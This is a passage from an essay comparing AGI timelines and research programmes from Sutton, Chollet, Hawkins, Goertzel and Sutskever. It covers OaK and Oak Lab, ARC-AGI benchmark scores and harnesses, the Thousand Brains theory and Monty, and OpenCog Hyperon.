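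Sutton overstates his case when he tells Sequoia that no AI system has learned a model and then planned with it, since LeCun's former group did that with V-JEPA 2 and its robot arms. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself. V-JEPA 2 doesn't contradict the narrower claim, because it plans one short robot movement after another and has nothing like an option. But the narrower claim means that nobody has yet shown that OaK's central idea works at scale.

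### One in four by 2030, even odds by 2040

In March 2025, after winning the Turing Award, Sutton told BetaKit there was a one-in-four chance that someone would be able to create human-like intelligence by 2030, and a 50/50 chance by 2040. He had already given the same odds in his undated slides, *Creating Human-level AI*. The slides chart the strength of Go programs up to 2014 and project that a computer will become world champion in 2025, so he must have made them between 2014 and AlphaGo's win in 2016.

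| Date | Event | By 2030 | By 2040 | Never | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2014 and 2016 | Someone first creates human-level AI | 25% | 50% | 10% | Sutton |
| Summer 2022 | Someone is able to create an AI "not unlike human beings" | About one in four | Not stated | Not stated | Amii |
| March 2025 | Someone is able to create human-like intelligence | One in four | 50/50 | Not stated | BetaKit |

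The middle row comes from *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific adviser.

In all three versions, the event is the creation of human-level AI, or the ability to create it. Sutton also describes the goal as understanding intelligence, which causes confusion. The announcement of his 2022 talk in Prague (Prague Computer Science Seminar, 2022) starts from the premise that a genuine understanding of intelligence is imminent. His slides combine the two ideas by defining the creation of human-level AI as the time when people understand the principles of intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". A theory that nobody could turn into a working machine would not meet that definition. It is less clear whether a machine built by scaling,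 without an understanding of why it worked, would meet it, though such a machine would fit the slide's question about when human-level AI will first be created.

The forecast also counts success by anyone, including the companies that build language models, although Sutton told BetaKit he doesn't think their direction leads to full intelligence. His odds that OaK or the Alberta Plan succeeds by 2030 must therefore be lower than one in four, unless he thinks nobody else has any chance. He has not published a figure for his own plan.

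Another slide puts the chance that human-level AI eventually happens at about 90%, which matches the 10% for "never" and leaves 40% for dates after 2040. The exception Sutton names is that humanity might destroy itself first. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that by May 2025 he was calling human-like AI "inevitable" in a keynote speech that urged people to welcome it. He may have dropped the 10%, or he may only have left the exception out of the speech.

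It's odd that the numbers stayed the same. Between the slides and the BetaKit interview, DeepMind beat the Go projection by about nine years, and neural networks learned to use language, which Sutton told Patel had surprised him. Ten years also passed without human-level AI, so by 2025 the one-in-four chance covered only five years instead of about fifteen. Sutton may have raised his estimate of the pace by just enough to keep both numbers, but more likely he never recalculated them after calling them an educated guess on the slide.

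His stated reason for the dates is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, which he said in 2022 would raise the odds dramatically with each year after 2030. This does not fit well with his 2025 talk, where he said that the biggest bottleneck was inadequate learning algorithms, because cheaper chips do not supply a missing algorithm by themselves. He could answer that they let a small group try more ideas, and that the methods he favours work better as computing power grows. That would explain why progress might speed up, but not why 2040 is the halfway point.

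He also said at MIT that the core of a generally intelligent agent might take about five pages of code. If so, both very early and very late dates for human-level AI are plausible. A handful of people could find the code without a vast budget, and outsiders might see little sign of progress beforehand, but the same people might also search for forty years and miss it.

### Carmack, Keen Technologies and the 2030 prototype

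In 2023, Google's parent company closed the DeepMind office that Sutton had co-founded in Edmonton. He announced a non-profit to carry out the Alberta Plan and then, on 25 September 2023, a partnership with Carmack. Carmack had founded Keen Technologies the year before and had raised $20 million from investors including Sequoia and Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke. Snyder (2023) reports in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* that the company had five people.

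The partners described their 2030 target in different ways. The announcement on Amii's website committed them to "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including "AGI signs of life", a phrase it did not define. Carmack told Snyder that Keen was loosely aiming for a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by around that time. Sutton's goal was more modest: fundamental algorithms that could feed into an intelligent program by 2030. None of these is a forecast of human-level AI by 2030. Carmack's version is the clearest, and a machine that fully met it would still be well short of adult intelligence.

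Carmack gave Snyder no probability. "We don't even have line of sight", he said, meaning that researchers could not yet list the problems they had to solve. But he had reason to believe that those problems were tractable and would not require "some inhuman level of insight". This is a reasonable basis for starting a company but a weak one for predicting a date, because researchers who can't list the remaining problems can't estimate how many there are.

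In May 2026, Sutton, who was still at Keen, told the MIT audience that he had no large-scale example of OaK. By then, about two-fifths of the time between the announcement and the start of 2030 had passed. OaK was only one possible route to Keen's prototype, so this doesn't show how far Carmack has got with others.

### Oak Lab

Later in 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen on good terms with Carmack to found Oak Lab in Toronto. In the announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton said that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience. He added that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Neither BetaKit nor the Sequoia interview gave a funding figure, though Sutton mentioned in the interview that he had talked to his hosts about investing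 that day. The founders plan to start with a few people who already share their views and grow slowly.

Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Most current methods go over stored examples many times, so this would reduce the computing needed and let a system learn from a single stream of experience. The company's long-term goal, which it calls its "holy grail", is an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

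Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, because storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported him by calculating that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about 100 times in ten years, so an agent that could run on 2,000 watts today would then need only 20. Five years would bring only about a tenfold improvement, so the agent would have to run on 200 watts today. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, it would improve 32 times in ten years, and the agent would have to run on about 640 watts today. Javed believes the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he described no system that does.

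The 20-watt target is a forecast about energy use, and Sutton did not use it to give a new date for human-level AI. He said only that the whole design was "within reach" and that he had inklings of how to do every step. His one nearer date was for continual deep learning, for which he hopes to have a "massively superior" method in the next couple of years (around 2028).

Javed told the hosts that the new algorithms would also work for language models, as long as developers trained a new model from scratch with them. If Oak Lab succeeds at stage 2, a language-model company that Sutton expects to fail might therefore benefit first, and human-level AI might arrive sooner and without OaK.

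Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, because a new approach won't match the best current systems at first. He thinks this is why the large AI companies, which have products to maintain, can't do the same. This is a fair point, but it means that poor benchmark scores over the next few years will be weak evidence against Oak Lab. A better test is whether a network can learn from one long stream of experience, without replaying old data, and still remember what it learned at the start. Sutton has worked on that problem for years, and if it is still unsolved in 2028, his estimate of a one-in-four chance by 2030 will be very hard to defend based on his own design.

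## François Chollet: deep learning combined with program search

Like Sutton, François Chollet cares more about how a machine learns than about what it already knows. He built public tests of the ability he thinks language models lack. Systems built on language models have since gone from near zero to near-perfect scores on the latest test in about six months, which is awkward for him. Unlike Sutton, he has changed his forecast in response to such results.

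### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet separates skill from intelligence. A chess program may play superbly because its designers wrote in good strategy or because it practised on millions of games, but its skill at chess doesn't show how well it would learn a different game. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from those it had encountered before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill on the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

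In a 2025 talk, Chollet compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, The Decoder reported. For years he argued that language models have only skill. On his account, they memorise templates from their training text and reapply them, so they get stuck on problems that need a new combination of ideas. More training text gives them more templates, which raises their skill without making them better at learning.

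Chollet's definition of intelligence has critics. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a benchmark based on the definition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

Chollet's dates are for AGI as his foundation, the ARC Prize, defines it. The foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A system could do most paid work and still miss that target if it needed far more practice than people do.

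### One puzzle, solved by search

Chollet's first benchmark was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this made-up puzzle, smaller than most real ones, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
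1 0 0     0 0 2     1 1 0     0 2 2     0 0 0     ? ? ?
1 1 0  →  0 2 2     1 0 0  →  0 0 2     1 0 0  →  ? ? ?
1 0 0     0 0 2     0 0 0     0 0 0     1 1 0     ? ? ?
```

Program synthesis is an automatic search for a short program that solves a task. Suppose the computer has a stock of operations, including "mirror left to right", "turn by 180 degrees" and "paint blue cells red". The search then goes like this:

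1. The computer tries every program with one operation. Painting gives the right colour in the wrong places, and mirroring gives the right places in the wrong colour, so nothing fits.
2. It tries programs with two operations. "Mirror, then paint" reproduces the first example. So does "turn, then paint", because the first shape looks the same when flipped top to bottom.
3. It checks both on the second example. Turning puts the shape at the bottom of the grid, but the correct answer has it at the top, so the computer drops that program.
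4. It runs "mirror, then paint" on the test grid and gets 0 0 0, then 0 0 2, then 0 2 2.

Two examples were enough, and the computer could check its rule cell by cell before answering.

As with a robot's plans, the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10 billion five-step programs. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, wrote that "deep learning is not enough" and proposed combining it with program search. A neural network takes the puzzle as input and predicts which operations are promising, and the search tries only those. If the network narrows 100 operations to five at each step, the search has only 3,125 five-step programs to try.

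One difficulty is that the network has to guess well on puzzles unlike those it trained on, which is close to what Chollet says networks are bad at. He can answer that a rough guess is enough because the search does the exact checking. But if the right operation isn't among the five, the search fails until it widens again, and the number of programs to check climbs back towards 10 billion.

The other part of his design is a shared library. When an agent solves a problem, it breaks the solution into reusable parts and uploads them for millions of other agents to use. "Mirror, then paint" would become one operation, and any later program that needed it would be a step shorter. Sutton's options shorten plans in much the same way.

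Some independent evidence supports combining deep learning with program search. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program searcher with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the first benchmark, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which they report is better than either part alone. But the two systems ran side by side, so this result doesn't test Chollet's idea of a network that steers the search.

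### Ndea

Chollet left Google after about ten years and, in January 2025, founded the company Ndea to build the design. His co-founder, Mike Knoop, also co-founded the software company Zapier and the ARC Prize. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* describes the original plan. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Knoop wanted to assemble "the world's top program synthesis team".

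By April 2026 Ndea had become more ambitious, describing its project in a post as "an alternative to Deep Learning itself". Deep learning relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Ndea instead wants to find the shortest symbolic model, in effect the shortest program, that explains the data. Gradient descent doesn't work on programs, because they can't be changed by tiny amounts that each reduce the error slightly, so Ndea proposes a substitute it calls "symbolic descent".

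According to Summify's automated summary of a March 2026 podcast, the approach has around a 10–15% chance of early success. If that is Chollet's own estimate, his forecast for AGI must rest on what the whole field will do, including the companies he criticises, rather than mainly on Ndea.

### From ten years to five, and then sooner

In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

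In August 2025 Chollet told Patel that his estimate of the time to AGI had dropped from ten years to five, which points to about 2030 (eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*). He changed it because the newest models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them, which he accepted as real "fluid intelligence", and not because of Ndea or the growing size of models. The models still learned nothing lasting from experience, a gap his shared library is meant to fill. eWeek reports no probability or condition for either figure, so it is unclear whether five years was a median or a best case.

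Chollet changed his view again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, presumably to before 2030.

Chollet shortened his timeline twice, each time because systems developed from language models did better than he expected. Those updates were reasonable, and his diagnosis could be right even if his dates are wrong.

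### Scores on the three benchmarks

ARC Prize runs models on ARC-AGI puzzles that it doesn't publish and calls the resulting scores verified. Developers also publish scores from their own runs, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026.

Models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason in writing, scored 75.7% in ARC Prize's test. ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine familiar ideas in new ways. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, which answer without that extra reasoning, scored 0% on it, and o3 scored 1–2%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both benchmarks, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

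The 0% scores are good evidence for a narrow version of Chollet's diagnosis, that training on more text does not by itself produce the ability to handle new problems. He stated this version in the abstract for a 2025 talk, writing that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*). The later scores are evidence against a broader version, that the companies would need a fundamentally different kind of system.

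ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People solved all 135 games. Its scoring, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, compares the number of actions that the machine and a person need on each level:

score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², with a maximum of 1

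The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1%. A machine that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score only 25%, so a low score doesn't mean that the machine solved few games. Only moves in the game count, so a model can compute for any length of time between them without lowering its score. This fits Chollet's definition, which is about experience, but it means the score doesn't reflect how much a run costs.

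ARC Prize measured the scores below without any special memory features for the model.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | The Decoder |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Alberto |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Alberto |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Alberto |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Pixel Magazine |
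| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

ARC Prize staff read 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A common failure was to understand what a single action did but misunderstand the game as a whole. Astra, by contrast, wrote in its notes the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves.

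### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and controls, among other things, what the model remembers.

The model plays each game over a series of separate requests. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it grows long, so the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that these two settings tripled its scores and better matched how people use its products.

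Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was switched off, far above its best result on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it.

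On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold rise in about two months. Many reports instead compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which is unfair because Astra got that score on a different harness.

Whether 99.9% is a fair score depends on what the harness contributes. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its main leaderboard because they can bring in human intelligence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-built a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for any game, and TNW notes that it uses documented features available to any developer. 99.9% therefore seems the more informative score for Chollet's question of whether a system built on a language model can learn unfamiliar games efficiently.

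This is still a result on one type of task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' caution that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, wrote that the foundation is not claiming Astra is AGI. On Artificial Analysis's broad index of knowledge, coding and reasoning tests, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as Sol, which lends some weight to the worry about measuring one class of puzzle.

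### Language models, or a first form of program search?

Chollet can reconcile these results with his diagnosis. After o3's breakthrough he suggested, calling it speculation, that the model was searching through many possible chains of written reasoning. Each chain is a series of steps for solving the problem, so he treats it as a program in ordinary language. On this reading, the companies added a rough form of program search to their language models and got the improvement he would have predicted. He also believes the major labs are working on program synthesis, though none has confirmed it.

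Astra's symbolic notes fit this reading, and Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called them "extraordinarily" vindicating (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust the ability is. The 96.7% score with reasoning switched off is harder to reconcile with this reading, because if Astra's performance came from searching through chains of reasoning, the score should have dropped much more. Astra could perhaps still work things out in its notes and by making moves, but that kind of search looks a lot like a language model playing a game.

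The part of such a system that proposes the steps is also still a neural network, trained on text and then on rewards. If such a system counts as program search, the claim that language models cannot reach AGI applies only to those that answer without working anything out, which no leading company relies on any more.

Some people think Chollet moves the goalposts. In June 2024 Patel suggested to him that a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) might soon score 80% on ARC, about the human average. TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* reports his answer that such a score could indicate AGI, though he would prefer it to come from a model not trained for the test. Models have since passed 80%, but he does not say that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 a poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted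 that language models would score well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it, and that he would release ARC-AGI-4.

The poster was right about the scores but wrong about Chollet's reaction. When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). When the rise came, he treated it as progress and shortened his timeline. Kamradt says the foundation made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A series of tests that each expose a remaining weakness is a sensible way to do research, and Chollet has held throughout that AGI has not arrived while people can still devise problems that are easy for them and too hard for AI.

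The objection is stronger against Chollet's diagnosis, because he has not said what result would convince him that language models, with the reasoning and memory that companies now add to them, are enough. Case and Danger describe the planned ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. If Chollet said what score on that test would convince him before companies start running their models on it, a high score could count against his diagnosis.

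## Jeff Hawkins and Ben Goertzel: designs outside mainstream deep learning

Chollet would still use a neural network to guide his program search, but Jeff Hawkins and Ben Goertzel depart further from current practice. Hawkins's software does not rely on a large network trained by gradient descent, and Goertzel treats neural networks as one of several methods that work on a shared store of knowledge. Both men have made forecasts whose dates have already passed.

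### The Thousand Brains theory

Hawkins made his name with the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain, produces intelligence. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the neocortex's circuitry looks much the same in the regions for sight, touch and language, and proposed that the sheet repeats one basic unit, the cortical column. In blind people, areas that normally process vision take on touch or hearing, which supports his idea. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an early 2025 interview, Hawkins said a human brain has about 150,000 columns, each with 50,000 to 100,000 neurons.

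Hawkins thinks that every column learns whole objects, whereas on the traditional account of vision, the first regions detect small features and later ones assemble them into objects. A column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina, which he compares to looking at the world through a straw. To learn a mug, it tracks the patch's position as it moves and records what it senses at each place. This requires a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the mug. Hawkins believes that columns get theirs from cells similar to grid cells, which elsewhere in the brain track the body's position in a room.

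Thousands of columns therefore hold their own models of the same mug, and they agree on what they are sensing by voting. Suppose someone reaches into a dark cupboard and knows three objects, a mug, a glass and a kettle:

| What each finger feels | Objects that fit |
|---|---|
| Smooth, curved side | Mug, glass, kettle |
| Handle | Mug, kettle |
| Open rim | Mug, glass |

Only the mug fits all three, so the columns can settle on it at once. A single finger would have to touch each place in turn. Vision researchers told Hawkins that movement can't be essential, because people recognise pictures shown too briefly for their eyes to move. He answers that people learn objects through movement, and voting then lets them recognise familiar ones without it.

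Human-level AI also needs to handle abstract knowledge. Hawkins thinks the cortex does this in the same way it handles physical objects such as mugs, so that a mathematical idea is a location and an operation is a movement to another one. He admits that he has only part of the explanation, and infers the rest from the similar anatomy of the regions involved. That inference is weaker than he suggests, because two identical chips can run different programs. Similar circuits make a shared method plausible but don't establish it. Rutt said most neuroscientists probably accept Mountcastle's idea, but not in Hawkins's strong form.

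Hawkins also uses the theory to explain what current AI lacks. In a March 2021 interview, he gave MIT Technology Review four minimum requirements for intelligence: learning by moving, many partial models that vote, continuous learning, and knowledge stored in reference frames. The forum user TruckElectric (2021) reposted the interview as *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain*. Sutton would accept continuous learning, and LeCun would accept something like learning by moving, but the other two requirements are distinctive to Hawkins.

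Hawkins doesn't reject language models as products. A passage from a Numenta interview, quoted in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, describes the company's technology for running them more cheaply. The technology draws on another feature of the cortex, where only about 2% of neurons are active at any moment. But he expects machines "intelligent in the same way we are" to work similarly to the brain.

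### Monty

Numenta began turning the theory into software around 2022. In November 2024 it released the code, called Monty, for anyone to use. A non-profit called the Thousand Brains Project now develops it under Viviane Clay.

Monty's basic part is the learning module, which plays the role of a column. A separate sensor module translates the readings of a camera or touch sensor into a common message format, so the same learning module can work with either. Learning modules vote by sending each other their guesses. Clay told Rutt that Monty learns an object from one pass of a touch sensor or 14 camera views. It can then recognise the object from a new angle, even when the readings are noisy.

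Monty's developers describe it in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) as a simple first-generation implementation. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reported the first quantitative test of the software, on perceiving three-dimensional objects. Monty needed a tiny amount of data compared with V-JEPA 2, but the comparison favors Monty because V-JEPA 2 learned how scenes in general develop, whereas Monty learned the shapes of particular objects.

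In early 2025 Monty did not yet manipulate anything. Clay's team had put off tests such as Atari games, which are full of moving objects, because Monty had no way to model how objects behave. The games in ARC-AGI-3 would have posed the same problem, and GPT-6 Astra now plays them about as efficiently as people do. Hawkins could reply that Astra had first learned from an enormous amount of text. That is a good reason to value his approach for learning quickly from little data on a robot, but a poor reason to expect it to reach human-level AI first.

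### What Hawkins has forecast

People in online discussions credit Hawkins with saying that a machine that can think like a human is "a matter of a few years, optimistically", which would be a best-case estimate. No primary source for the remark has turned up, and without its date, readers can't check whether the forecast was right.

Hawkins's 2004 book, *On Intelligence*, presented the brain as constantly making predictions. BrainFacts' *Jeff Hawkins Answers "Why Can't a Computer Be More like a Brain?"* (2007) summarises a lecture he gave that year on how principles from biology would drive many of the next decade's advances in computing. He later told Harris (2014) why his approach would eventually overtake deep learning.

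His boldest forecast came that December at a conference in San Mateo, California. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said, according to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a blog post that reproduces a report by the trade paper EE Times. According to the blog's headline, "this" meant reverse engineering the cortex. The EE Times reporter also wrote about "enlightened machines in the next five years", and 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) promised thinking and reasoning computers in its headline.

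| Date | What he expected | Due | Result so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Principles from biology drive many advances in computing | 2017 | Partly right, but through deep learning | BrainFacts |
| December 2014 | To "finish this off" | End of 2019 | Missed, if he meant thinking machines | *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* |
| 2019 | AGI within 20 years | 2039 | Open | *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* |
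| March 2021 | Robots that can build a habitat on Mars | About 2100 | Open | TruckElectric |
| Early 2025 | Monty finished in less than 20 years | Before 2045 | Open | The Jim Rutt Show |

The 2019 entry is a listener's summary of a podcast, and "within 20 years" comes from its title, so the figure may not be in Hawkins's own words.

Hawkins's December 2014 forecast that he would finish within five years did badly even on the generous reading. In 2021 he described the research behind his new book as less than five years old, so he made the forecast before he had the central idea of his present theory. Around 2019, roughly on schedule, Numenta did decide that it understood the brain well enough to start applying its ideas to AI, but in 2025 Hawkins was still working out how the brain represents a stapler opening and closing.

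His 2021 answer about Mars seems much more cautious, but it concerns a harder target, robots that can repair tools and solve new problems without help from Earth. Someone could expect human-level AI in the 2040s and still think such robots will take much longer, because they also need bodies that work on Mars. His 2025 remark is about finishing a technology that other people can build on, which he compared to the Linux operating system. None of these statements includes a probability.

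Hawkins's forecasts for human-like machines all depend on the assumption that the method a column uses to recognise a cup also produces language, mathematics and planning. If it does, engineers need to get only one kind of module right and copy it. If it doesn't, Monty could become an excellent perception system for robots and bring human-level AI no closer. Hawkins agreed with Rutt that this is a bet, but said he felt as sure of it as he once had that billions of people would carry computers in their pockets. He was right about the computers, even though a colleague had told him to stop saying it. But that forecast was about demand for a machine engineers already knew roughly how to make.

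### Hyperon's shared store

Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog Foundation and the company SingularityNET, thinks AI researchers have already invented most of the methods needed for human-level AI and now have to combine them properly. His system for doing so, OpenCog Hyperon, is built around the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a metagraph. Unlike a line in an ordinary graph, which connects two points, a link in a metagraph can join several items at once, including other links, so the Atomspace can hold statements about statements.

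In this invented example, three methods work on the same store:

1. A neural network looks at a photograph and stores the statement that the animal is a cat, with a probability of 90%.
2. The store already says that 80% of cats purr. A logical rule combines the two statements and adds that this animal purrs, with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The true figure is higher if some other animals purr too.
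3. An evolutionary search looks for a better rule. It generates many small programs that guess from an animal's weight and ears whether it purrs, keeps the most accurate, alters and recombines them, and repeats. It puts the winner in the store.
4. The logical rules can now use that program's guesses as evidence, and developers can use them to train the neural network.

Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy". MeTTa, a programming language his team designed for Hyperon, lets programs share the store with facts. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that a MeTTa program is a piece of the Atomspace and works by rewriting other pieces. One program can therefore inspect and change another, or change itself. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes the language formally, but largely leaves the case that it could support human-like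 thought to earlier work.

The difficulty is deciding what to work on. A store with a million statements contains about 500 billion pairs that a logical rule might try to combine, and almost all of them would produce nothing useful. Earlier versions of OpenCog gave each item an importance score to help the system choose. It is still unknown whether such scores can guide a system with human-level knowledge. Chollet's design raises a similar question about whether its network can choose the right operations.

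Goertzel told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that language models are an "amazing knowledge oracle" that can plug into this system's main loop but should not be its centre. He says they are bad at checking ideas against reality, at several kinds of memory and at real creativity, and he shares Sutton's complaint that they don't learn during use. He points out that companies already make up for some of these weaknesses by connecting models to code interpreters, proof checkers and outside memory.

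Those products support his belief in combining methods, but they leave the language model in charge and add the logic as a tool, which he thinks doesn't go far enough. He has yet to show that the reverse arrangement does better. He says his own team and others have prototyped all the missing abilities, but the hard part of his plan is getting separate prototypes to work together.

### What Goertzel has forecast

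Around 2007, Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Ten years passed without human-level AGI. When Shapira raised this in 2026, Goertzel said that humanity certainly hadn't tried, because people with money weren't interested until ChatGPT.

This is a fair reading of the title, but it makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because he did not say how much money or how many researchers would count as really trying. If the ten years start instead with the surge of investment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they end in late 2032. He now gives 2032 as a possible late date, so the old forecast may still be properly tested.

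In early 2024, Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reported that Goertzel thought the first AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030, and possibly in 2027. Two years later he gave Shapira almost the same answer, saying 2029, or perhaps 2027 or 2032. His estimate has barely changed, which is to his credit, because many forecasters keep AGI a fixed number of years away. He gave no probabilities, so the range shows only roughly how unsure he is.

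Goertzel takes the 2029 date from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 extended the trend in computing power and concluded that by about then an affordable computer would match the human brain and software would catch up. Goertzel says he agreed with the date at the time. If so, he held two compatible views in 2007, that human-level AGI could come by 2017 with a great effort and would come by about 2029 without one.

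The 2029 forecast does not depend on Hyperon. Goertzel told Shapira that either scaling up language models or combining many methods would fit Kurzweil's trend, though he expects his own group to reach human-level AI first.

Goertzel's forecast depends on computing power, and he and LeCun disagree hugely about how much is needed to match a human brain. IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* quotes Goertzel as expecting a single computer to have roughly the power of a human brain by 2029 or 2030. In 2024, LeCun estimated that matching one brain would take at least 100,000 graphics chips. Nobody knows how much computation the brain performs, so either could be right. If LeCun is closer, meeting Goertzel's date would require software far more efficient than the brain, or a data centre instead of the single machine in Kurzweil's argument. AI companies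 now have data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, so Goertzel could be right about the date even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

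## Sutskever, Karpathy and Marcus: critics without a published design of their own

Each forecast so far came from someone who has proposed their own design. Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Gary Marcus also think current language models fall short, but none of them has published a complete alternative. If having a design were the main reason critics expect human-level AI soon, these three should give much later dates, but Sutskever and Karpathy do not. Sutskever is an imperfect comparison because his company has an approach it keeps secret.

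### Sutskever on why models generalise badly

Sutskever told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, that AI went through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In the age of scaling, companies could improve a model by putting more data and computing power into a bigger network. They loved this recipe because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas a research project might find nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models. He expects the companies' current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", while still bringing in enormous revenue.

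Sutskever is puzzled that models do very well on hard tests while their effect on the economy lags far behind. He gives the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. His preferred explanation concerns how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text, when they reward it for solving practice tasks. He suspects that staff base these tasks on the tests on which they want the next model to do well.

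This would do little harm if models applied what they learned to a wide range of tasks. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so, and he thinks their fundamental problem is that they "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

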